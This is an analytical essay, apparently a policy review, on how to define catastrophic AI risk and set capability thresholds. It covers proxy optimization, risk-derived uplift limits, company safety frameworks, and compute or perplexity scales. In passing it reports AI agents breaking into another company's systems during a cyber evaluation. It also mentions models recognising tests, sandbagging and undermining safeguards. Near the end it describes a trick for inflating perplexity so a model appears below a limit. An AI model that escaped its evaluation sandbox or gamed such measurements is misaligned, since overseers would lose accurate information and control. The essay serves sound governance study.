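The theorems also describe only what happens as power grows without limit. In the railway example, if all four settings are equally likely at first, the exponential rule gives a 70% chance of a crash at a power of 10 and more than 99% at 50. The definition of a catastrophic proxy does not distinguish between a proxy that becomes dangerous at a power of 10 and one that does so at 10 million.

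The paper suggests a safer design called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the actions with the highest proxy rewards. In the 1,000-policy example, a quantilizer that chose from the top 10% would pick the exploit 1% of the time and average a true value of 0.58, much better than the 0.39 available under the exponential rule. But one that chose from the top 0.1% would always pick the exploit. The method a developer uses to limit optimization can therefore matter as much as how strict the limit is.

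### Catastrophe compared with what?

The most direct criticism of these definitions comes from one of the two groups, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026). *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* calls it "problematic" to define catastrophe by what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, as they had done in an early version of their previous paper. That definition works only if such an agent would do terrible things, which depends on non-obvious facts about the environment, and it comes close to assuming what the theorems are supposed to explain.

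They also criticize *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* for using the worst possible outcome as its reference point for full catastrophe. Only a malicious agent would aim for that outcome, whereas the usual worry is about an agent that does harm as a by-product, as people harm animals when they clear a rainforest. They add that the paper's level for partial catastrophe is not tied to any reference point.

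Their new definition uses a baseline value and an orthogonal value. The baseline value is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected value of a future that has nothing to do with human preferences, which they make precise by using the future with the shortest description as a computer program. In the building game Minecraft, this could be a world of random blocks or of nothing but air. Such a world would contain none of the city a player had spent years building, but it would also be very unlikely to contain anything the player hates.

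A number η between 0 and 1 sets how far performance must fall from the baseline towards the orthogonal value to count as catastrophic:

performance ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In the worked example, a grid of 48 by 48 squares, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so setting η to 0.5 puts the catastrophe threshold at 3.9. About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the state people have already reached, and the rest comes from improvements they will make later. An agent that froze the grid in its present state would therefore score about 4.1, which is worse than having no agent but just above the threshold. It would do harm without causing a catastrophe, as would a robot that knocks over a vase.

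This definition specifies the comparison that many risk criteria leave out, but nobody can calculate the value of a whole future with no trace of human preferences. The answer also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the ideal city had the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues dismiss such languages as pathological.

A bigger concern for a drafter is that both of the group's definitions use averages. In the 1,000-policy example, average true value is still above zero at a pressure of 4, even though the agent chooses the exploit almost one time in three. If the exploit were irreversible, few people would accept that risk. Limiting the chance of choosing it to 1% would cap the pressure at about 1.3, well below the level where average true value peaks. A criterion for catastrophe should therefore limit the probability of the harm as well as the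 average result.

### What a drafter can use

The theorems give good reason to think that a danger point can exist, and that testing at low optimization pressure may not reveal it. They do not show where it lies for a real model. It was easy to find in the 1,000-policy example only because we knew how many exploits there were, how the proxy scored them and how much harm they did, and a developer who knew all that could remove the exploits.

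Real models may not meet the assumptions either. Marklund and his co-authors assume a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment. Developers usually train a model and then deploy it with fixed weights. Such a model is not explicitly maximizing an objective while people use it, though it may behave as if it were. The paper does not establish when such systems are safe. It also suggests letting an agent keep learning what the designer wants, which would remove the assumption of a fixed objective.

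An incomplete objective also isn't enough to show that a system is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. When the 1,000-policy example has no exploits, its proxy is still incomplete, but more optimization pressure only helps. When a system fails, investigators also need to check whether the objective was at fault or whether the system learned or carried out its task badly.

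A drafter can still base testing requirements on these results. The rules could require developers to measure real outcomes separately from the score the system optimizes, and to stop increasing optimization pressure when the two diverge. New tools can create new exploits, which is another reason for the audits that Sharkey and colleagues recommend before a developer expands a system's affordances. However, a limit on optimization pressure would not bind anyone who stole the weights.

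The theory also assumes that the designer wants a good outcome. If a terrorist group asks an agent for help with a weapon, the agent may understand the group's wishes perfectly and never exploit a flaw in its objective. A more accurate objective would make the agent more useful to the group, so a criterion that covers misuse has to start from what the system would enable malicious users to do.

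## Deriving a capability threshold from a path to harm

Most AI companies that set thresholds start from what a model would enable someone to do rather than from its general strength. They describe a path to a particular disaster, name the ability that would make that path possible, and attach safeguards to that ability. Companies usually call the description a threat model. Koessler and colleagues prefer "risk model" because "threat model" comes from security work and may lead people to focus on attackers.

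### From a tolerable risk to an ability

The method recommended by Koessler and colleagues has three steps:

1. Set a risk threshold, which states how likely a harm of a given size may be.
2. Build a risk model that traces the paths from a model's capabilities to that harm. It should ideally cover every path, but they accept that companies will have to begin with a few important ones.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold if nobody added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold.

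The risk model also helps a company identify the safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit. In the third step, the company can draw on near misses, small-scale harms and trends in what models can do. US nuclear regulators similarly use general safety goals to decide which new requirements to impose on power plants.

A company that skips the first step can easily set inconsistent thresholds. It might spend heavily on preventing a small risk from persuasion while its threshold for autonomous systems allows a risk a hundred times larger. Measuring both risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths per year, would reveal the difference. A company that starts from the harm is also less likely to guard against an ability that turns out to be harmless, and it can look for cheaper safeguards as the technology changes.

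Without a capability threshold, deciding whether a model exceeds the risk threshold would mean estimating its risk directly. Koessler and colleagues advise against relying on such estimates, mainly because they are so unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates depend on modelling and expert opinion, which work poorly for rare disasters. The necessary information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and society's weak points.

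A strict limit on estimated risk would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack would make it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate. A general-purpose model, like electricity, has far more consequences than anyone can trace, so regulators would have to specify which ones count. They would also have to decide how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Companies already make those choices whenever they release a model, but rarely state them.

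Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. Even if the estimated risk is too high, a company could keep a capability threshold unchanged if it has good reason to doubt the estimate or if the capability brings large benefits. This is sensible while risk estimates are poor, but it gives companies back some of the discretion that setting a threshold in advance is meant to remove.

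### Twenty attempts a year

This example uses invented numbers to show how to derive a threshold and how easily the result can change. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a certain kind of biological attack, and each has a 0.05% chance of success without AI help. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.9995^20, or about 1%.

A regulator decides that a new AI model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to that risk, which would raise it from 0.995% to 1.095%. If *p* is the chance that each attempt succeeds with the model's help, the limit is reached when 1 − (1 − *p*)^20 equals 1.095%, so *p* is about 0.055%. The model may therefore make each attempt at most 1.1 times as likely to succeed as it would be without help.

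That calculation assumes the number of attempts stays the same, but a model that makes an attack look easier may also persuade more groups to try.

| Attempts per year with the model | Highest allowed chance per attempt | Allowed uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.055% | 1.10 times |
| 21 | 0.052% | 1.05 times |
| 22 | 0.050% | 1.00 times |
| 25 | 0.044% | 0.88 times |
| 40 | 0.028% | 0.55 times |

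Two extra attempts use up almost the whole allowance, even if the model gives no useful help. With 25 attempts, the model would have to make each group less likely to succeed than before to stay within the allowance, perhaps by improving society's defences. A criterion that limits only the help given to each attacker would miss the risk from extra attempts.

Safeguards, by contrast, raise the allowed uplift. If only five of the 20 groups can get the model to help them, those five can each have up to a 0.070% chance, an uplift of 1.4 times. If only one group can, the allowed uplift is about three times. An ability that would be intolerable without safeguards can therefore be tolerable with good ones, so the method first derives the threshold for a model without safeguards and then adds them.

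The starting risk matters even more:

| Chance per attempt without the model | Yearly risk without the model | Allowed uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 1% | 1.1 times |
| 0.005% | 0.1% | 2 times |
| 0.0005% | 0.01% | 11 times |

Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance that an attack of this kind succeeds. That disagreement would move the threshold from a barely noticeable improvement to a doubling, even if everyone agreed on how much risk to tolerate and what the model could do.

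The example limits the added risk in percentage points, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, because a 5% rise in deaths matters far more for heart attacks than for shark attacks. They also note that it is often unclear whether the starting risk should include the AI systems already in use, and whether those include the company's own. This matters because, if each new model is compared with the company's previous one, ten models in a row could each add 0.1 percentage points without breaching the limit, and together roughly double the risk.

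The tolerance must also match the range of harms it covers. US regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. A regulator who allowed an extra 0.1 percentage points for each of ten kinds of AI-assisted attack would accept up to about one extra percentage point overall.

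### An uplift too small to see

An uplift of 1.1 times is also very hard to detect. Researchers would need over three million attempts with the model, and as many without it, to tell a 0.055% chance of success from a 0.05% chance by the usual statistical standards (a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference).

Breaking the attack into stages helps. Suppose it has five stages, and a group has about a 22% chance of getting through each one, which gives a 0.05% chance overall. Raising the chance at a single stage from 22% to 24% would then add all the risk the regulator allows. Researchers would still need nearly 6,000 participants in each study group to detect that difference. With about 70 in each, they could detect a doubling from 22% to 44%, but a model that caused such a doubling would add almost one percentage point to the yearly risk, ten times what the regulator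 allows.

A stricter tolerance makes the problem worse. According to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the accepted yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. Even if the regulator copied the loosest limit, the allowed uplift would be about 1.0001 times. These limits often apply to a single plant or tunnel, so it may be unreasonable to copy them for a model that people use all over the world. But the calculation explains why companies don't write "1.1 times" into their policies. Instead, they describe an ability large enough for testers to recognise. They should leave a margin, because the risk may become intolerable before a model fully has that ability.

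### What makes a good tripwire

Karnofsky gives the most explicit criteria for choosing that ability. His tripwires belong to "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not. He looks for five things:

- **A plausible threat model.** If people used the model widely without special safeguards, it would add to the risks that society already faces.
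- **Safeguards that are hard to provide.** If a cheap, quick measure would remove the risk, a developer can simply take it as soon as the risk looks possible. Commitments made in advance are for measures that take much longer.
- **Very high potential damage,** even after society has responded with its own countermeasures.
- **A description that testers can work from.** It should be clear enough to guide the design of what he calls a limit eval.
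- **An ability that might arrive fairly soon.**

A limit eval is the hardest relevant test that someone could, in principle, run within a year or so. To test for help with weapons, it might require the model to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to help a real attacker, because controlled tests differ from the outside world. But no practical test could then show whether it was able to, so Karnofsky would have the developer assume that the model has the dangerous ability and act accordingly.

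Limit evals are expensive, but testers can also use them to design cheaper tests. Suppose testers can show that a model must answer certain laboratory questions correctly before it could guide an amateur through the whole task. A model that fails those questions is probably far from the tripwire, though passing them is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it.

To decide what might arrive soon, Karnofsky mostly considers abilities that some people already have. He imagines an expert who works remotely and asks what would happen if someone could run many copies of that expert. This rules out more speculative systems that can change the world in arbitrary ways. He also leaves out some dangers because another tripwire should be triggered first. For example, a system that could do research in many fields might be dangerous in several ways, but he expects the ability to do AI research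 to be a good early sign.

His six candidates cover advice to non-experts on chemical and biological weapons, help for state weapons programmes, persuasion, help for state hacking operations, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and AI research. Vague adverbs are hard to avoid even with good criteria, and four of the six descriptions contain the word "dramatically". He meant the descriptions as a sketch and paired them with limit evals to make them more precise.

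OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a different set of five criteria to decide which capabilities to track. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm is "net new" if nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Karnofsky considers whether the safeguards are difficult, but OpenAI does not. OpenAI's last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly enough for people to respond.

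### How companies word their tiers

OpenAI defines two tiers in each of three areas. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it carries a meaningful risk of creating a new route that has no precedent. A High model needs safeguards before release and stronger security during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

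The April 2025 version still appears to be current. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach, and in August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced plans to revise it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews that supplement the tiers and take place before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release.

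Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It also has one for AI research. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The table gives examples from all three companies, two of which are older. Anthropic's threshold for state weapons programmes dates from March 2025, and Karnofsky quotes the Google DeepMind level as it stood in 2024.

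| Tier | Ability | Words that call for judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | "meaningful"; "basic relevant technical background" |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enabling an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completing the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | "highly dangerous"; "novel" |
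| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks | "bottlenecks"; "reasonably hardened targets" |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | With tools, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carrying out novel attacks from a general goal | "tool-augmented"; "many"; "hardened" |
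| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Having the same impact as a "mid-career research engineer assistant" for every OpenAI researcher | "highly performant"; "equivalent" |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | Acting as a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 | "superhuman"; "generational"; "sustainably" |
| Anthropic, state weapons programmes (2025) | Being able to "substantially uplift" the programmes of "moderately resourced" states | "substantially"; "moderately resourced" |
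| Anthropic, AI research (2026) | Fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one | "progress" |
| Google DeepMind, biological (2024) | "Significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" | "significantly"; "severe harm" |

These wordings are much better than "powerful enough to cause catastrophe", because each describes something testers can look for. The remaining vagueness is mostly about degree. In the example of 20 attempts, an uplift of 1.1 times would have to count as "meaningful" assistance to keep within the tolerance, but most people would probably use the word only for a much larger uplift.

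The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so its baseline stays the same as AI improves. Google DeepMind's 2024 wording compared the model with "other means", which could include a competitor's model. If a competitor released a free system that gave novices the same help, Google DeepMind's model might no longer count as adding anything.

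OpenAI's definition of its Critical tier for cybersecurity does not specify what access a model should be given in testing. *Path to Astra*, in which the company announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached that tier, describes it as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". The framework itself uses only the term "tool-augmented". An outside tester cannot tell from either phrase whether to provide standard hacking software, the target's source code or an employee's password, and the result may depend on the choice. *Path to Astra* also refers to a model working "without a person guiding each step", while the framework rules out any human intervention. A system that needed a person's help at two steps out of fifty would meet the first description but not the second.

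A threshold with numbers in it can still be ambiguous. The February 2026 wording of Anthropic's AI research threshold could refer either to doubling researchers' productivity or to doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and in April Anthropic specified the second meaning. If researchers spend half their time waiting for computers to finish experiments, a model that doubles the speed of everything else cuts the total time by only a quarter, so progress speeds up by a third. That model would meet the threshold on the first reading but fall well short on the second.

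Whether a model meets CB-2 depends largely on which weapons count as "novel". Experts might disagree about whether a slightly altered version of a known pathogen qualifies. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026 to follow its threat model more closely, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for both novel weapons and AI research. Anyone judging a model against them should check the version in force.

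Some judgement is unavoidable, and a precise number can be worse than a vague description if it measures the wrong thing. A company could replace "meaningful assistance" with a score of 80% on a biology exam, but a model might score 85% and still be useless in a laboratory. It is better to keep the description and publish, before testing, which results would meet it. OpenAI comes closest to this with its Critical tier for self-improvement, which requires progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the acceleration would already have happened by the time anyone could measure it.

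### What the assessors found missing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, shows how far companies are from deriving their thresholds in this way. Assessors from SaferAI scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each score. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions.

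One researcher initially scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The assessors read only the published frameworks, so a company with good practices but a framework that gave little detail would score badly. They also scored whether a company had made a commitment, not whether it was wise, so a company could score well with a threshold that was far too high.

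Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Anthropic's score applies to a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Companies scored especially low on the first step of the derivation, setting a risk tolerance. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company scored more than 10% for stating its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI received 10% for putting figures on severe harm, but it did not give the probability it would accept. In the example of 20 attempts, this would be like specifying the attack without the 0.1 percentage points, so nobody could calculate the allowed uplift.

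The assessors found somewhat more progress on the second step. Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or paths to harm, and xAI had broken the development of a biological weapon into five steps. But no company had published probabilities or severity scores for its scenarios.

On the third step, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful. Google DeepMind tied its levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither "heightened" nor "severe". It also described its levels for misaligned AI as "exploratory" and set no risk acceptance criteria for them.

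The wording of safeguards was no more precise. Meta aimed to reduce risk to "moderate" levels without defining them, and xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as allowing at most 1% of attempts to get around a model's refusals to succeed. Without such a target, an outsider cannot work out how many of the 20 groups would get help from the model.

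Ten of the twelve companies also scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the model, such as more capable attackers. This omission is serious because the allowed uplift depends as much on the number of attempts and the starting chance of success as on anything inside the model.

The scores are low partly because the field is young, while aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and partly because the assessors deliberately set a demanding standard. The estimates are so uncertain that a company might reasonably fear a published probability would look more reliable than it is. It could still publish a range and explain which assumptions matter most, as in the tables above for the invented attack.

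### Harms that nobody listed

The main objection to this method is that it covers only the threats someone has listed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi complains that OpenAI's framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". A model could stay below every threshold and still cause a catastrophe in a way that nobody had described or could measure.

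The lists differ in ways that suggest omissions. Karnofsky includes persuasion, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moves it to other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Cohere rejects nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them immature. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable would exclude most of the gradual harms that Kasirzadeh calls accumulative. The assessors found that no company had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and all twelve scored 10% or less on that criterion.

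OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories", which it studies but does not yet treat as full thresholds. They include long-range autonomy, deliberately underperforming in tests, and undermining safeguards. This list makes it less likely that a danger will be missed, but someone still has to think of each category.

A developer can also list the right threat but apply its safeguards at the wrong stage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hacking was already on OpenAI's list, but its main safeguards against misuse applied to release rather than testing. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", with stricter monitoring and isolation throughout training.

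A general measure of strength should show when a model has become much stronger overall, even if nobody has thought of the particular harm it could cause. This is one attraction of perplexity, which OpenAI proposed in November 2026 as a basis for shared thresholds.

One objection is that developers cannot use a general measure to decide which safeguard to apply. Suppose two models have the same overall score, but one developer removed most of the advanced biology from its model's training data. That model may need limits on its use of hacking tools, while the other may need filters that block dangerous biological advice. OpenAI itself would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and progress past the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model.

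This reply is convincing for safeguards aimed at a particular harm, but less so for safeguards that help against many harms, such as secure storage of model weights, isolated training environments and slower development. A developer could reasonably tie these broader safeguards to a general measure of capability and use named capabilities to choose the harm-specific ones. A sharp rise in the general measure could also require the developer to look for threats missing from its list before it continues training.

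## Using one general scale such as training compute or perplexity

Tying broad safeguards to a single number is attractive because people can often check the number early, before anyone has built tests for particular dangers. It also requires no list of threats, and it applies to all developers in the same way. Two companies may interpret "meaningful assistance" differently, but 10^25 operations is the same amount of arithmetic for both.

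All of this is worth little unless the number tracks something that matters. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, and OpenAI has proposed perplexity.

### Training compute and its decay

The EU AI Act's presumption applies above 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's average speed and the planned training time. For example, 10,000 chips averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second each would pass the EU threshold in 29 days and California's in 290.

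A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as researchers find better training methods and better data, because developers then need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If efficiency improves threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, in three years.

| Years later | Cost of the same ability if efficiency triples each year | If it improves sixfold each year |
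| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

Even at the slower rate, after three years a developer could train 27 such models with the compute that one used to require, and none of them would exceed the threshold.

To keep catching models with the same dangerous ability, a regulator would have to lower the compute threshold every year. But chips also get faster and companies buy more of them, so more models pass 10^25 operations, including some far behind the leaders. The developers of those weaker models then have a reason to ask for a higher threshold. Both sides can be reasonable, because a threshold can be meant to catch a fixed level of danger or only the leading models. Drafters have to decide which purpose it serves before changing it.

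Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when people use it. A common rule of thumb is that a language model uses two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, a 500-token answer from a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 10^14 operations. Writing 50,000 tokens of reasoning first raises the total to about 10^16, and may let the model solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. Ten thousand such attempts take about 10^20 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the EU figure, and none of those operations count as training.

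Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, thinks perplexity would be a much better basis than compute alone for controlling the pace of AI development, because gains in compute efficiency seem to account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A compute threshold misses those gains, but perplexity reflects them if they produce a model that predicts text better.

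### What perplexity measures

In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. At each step it gives every possible token a probability. If it gave the token that actually comes next a probability *p*, its surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. As Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains, this is also the least number of bits needed to store the token for someone who has the same model, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprise:

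perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ *p*)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16. The surprises are 1, 1, 2 and 4 bits, which average 2, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to 3 bits, so a fall from 8 to 4 reduces the average by one bit per token. Encoding a text of a million tokens would take 2 million bits instead of 3 million.

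### OpenAI's published curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that modern AI's intelligence comes mostly from training a good predictor on a very large amount of data, and that other techniques mostly harness it. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. He also published OpenAI's scores, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

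The scores are cross-entropy losses, which are logarithms of perplexity. The middle column assumes natural logarithms, which are usual in machine learning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) report the levels at which OpenAI noticed new abilities.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
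| --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive use of step-by-step written reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | "Transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative capabilities expected, of an unknown kind |

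The differences are small, but they compound because they apply to every token. When the score falls from 0.76 to 0.69, the model's probability for the right token rises by about 7%, as a geometric average. Over a program of 1,000 tokens, this makes the model's probability for the exact program about 2.5 × 10^30 times as high.

The curve is not at all smooth. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Scores then improved sharply from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and improved further with the next internal model. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the steep progress of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape results from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits having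 little held-out data, which is text kept out of training for testing. OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

### What developers would have to show

Pachocki proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, and models to become better at recognising tests (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

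Altman and Brockman took the same approach on 30 November when they called for limits on superintelligence. They described perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that their model is monitorable, meaning that people can still follow what it is doing and why. Altman and Brockman chose this condition because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

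Neither proposal includes a numerical limit. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities will appear, not a limit. Monitorability has no pass mark either. An agreement might require monitors to catch at least 990 of 1,000 staged attempts at sabotage, with testers trying hard to make the attempts succeed. Without such a pass mark, a developer would know when to stop but not when it could start again.

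Using perplexity only to determine when developers have to stop and demonstrate safeguards answers one objection to it, because nobody then has to prove that a particular score causes a particular harm. The score only has to fall reliably before models become too hard to monitor, and one company's curve is not enough to establish whether it does.

### Comparing scores and cheating on them

Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki conceding four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure: developers use different training and test data, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering perplexity, and nobody knows the lowest possible score.

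The way developers divide text into tokens makes comparison harder still. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token and would make its models seem closer to any fixed limit. For example, suppose two models both need 120 bits to store the same 600-character passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150. The first uses 1.2 bits per token and the second 0.8, so the second has lower perplexity per token even though both compress the passage equally well.

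| | 100 tokens | 150 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bits per token | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Perplexity | 2.30 | 1.74 |
| Bits per character | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The models predict the passage equally well, but a perplexity limit of 2 would apply only to the one that splits it into more tokens. Several OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was easy. They are right about the arithmetic, since bits per character (last row) do not depend on how the text is split into tokens.

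Differences in data are harder to remove. OpenAI's figures come from held-out data from its internal codebase, according to The Vanguard USA. A model trained on OpenAI's other code would probably predict that data better than an equally able model from a competitor, because it would have learned the company's habits and software libraries. Outsiders also cannot check the scores without the code, a problem Pachocki does not list. An independent body could keep new text secret and test every developer's model on it. It would have to replace the text regularly, because a model that had memorised a leaked copy would score far too well.

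thezvi thinks comparisons between companies can wait, because the most useful information at first is how scores change within one family of models. That would be enough for spotting a sudden acceleration. It would not be enough for a common limit, which has to mean the same thing to every company that accepts it.

It is hard to space out a series of limits because the lowest possible score is unknown. Some of the text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so the score can't reach zero. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only 15%. Pachocki expects small improvements near the lowest score to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so equal steps in perplexity could become more dangerous as models approach it.

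A developer facing a limit could also cheat by making its model look worse than it is. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman writes that it is surely easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. For example, the model could spread 10% of its probability evenly over all tokens. The probability of each correct token would then fall by at most a tenth, which adds at most 0.105 to the natural logarithm of perplexity. A model at 0.69 on that log scale could therefore report a score close to 0.8 and appear to be well short of Pachocki's window. It would still rank the tokens in the same order, so it would write the same text if it always picked the most likely one.

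An inspector with access to the model could detect and undo this trick. Davidmanheim thinks a pretraining score is harder to game than most other measures, although he agrees that deliberately sabotaging it on a known dataset would be trivial. The score is therefore much more useful if inspectors can run the test themselves.

### Does good prediction mean strong steering?

A criterion for catastrophe concerns what a system can bring about, but perplexity, even if measured perfectly, shows only how well a model predicts text. Perplexity and optimization power both use logarithms of probabilities, but perplexity depends on the probability the model assigned to a text, while optimization power depends on how unlikely a result would have been without the optimizer.

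There is a good argument for linking a model's skill at prediction to what it can do. Knowing how to repair a fault helps a model predict the next line of a program that repairs it, and being able to prove a theorem helps it predict the end of the proof. A developer can then turn prediction into action by asking the model which command an expert would type next and running that command. This fits Pachocki's view that other techniques harness what pretraining has produced.

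But a person or model can predict outcomes well without being good at steering them. A weather forecaster may predict a storm perfectly and still be unable to divert it. Similarly, a model trained on chess games between beginners would lower its perplexity by learning to expect their blunders, and if it played the moves it predicted, it would play like a beginner.

Perplexity is also an average, and a dangerous skill may affect very few tokens. Suppose 100 tokens in a million-token test describe a rare weapons technique. If extra training cuts the surprise at each of them from 10 bits to 1, the average falls by only 0.0009 bits per token. Slightly worse guesses about spelling elsewhere in the test could cancel this out. A test of software code might not contain the technique at all.

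OpenAI's models are the best evidence against relying on perplexity alone. GPT-5.2 could do far more than GPT-4, but a limit on perplexity would barely have distinguished between them. thezvi concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Davidmanheim and Stein-Perlman both consider a limit on pretraining scores insufficient because developers could keep making models more dangerous in this way while staying within it.

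O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity does not show what an agent will do with an API key, which lets a program use an online service. He would test whether models complete tasks, stay within their permissions and behave safely in isolated environments. His objection concerns what a model's access allows it to do (affordances) and what it tends to do (propensity), and no measure of prediction covers either. The objection is convincing against using perplexity to approve a release, but much less convincing against using perplexity to decide when to run those tests.

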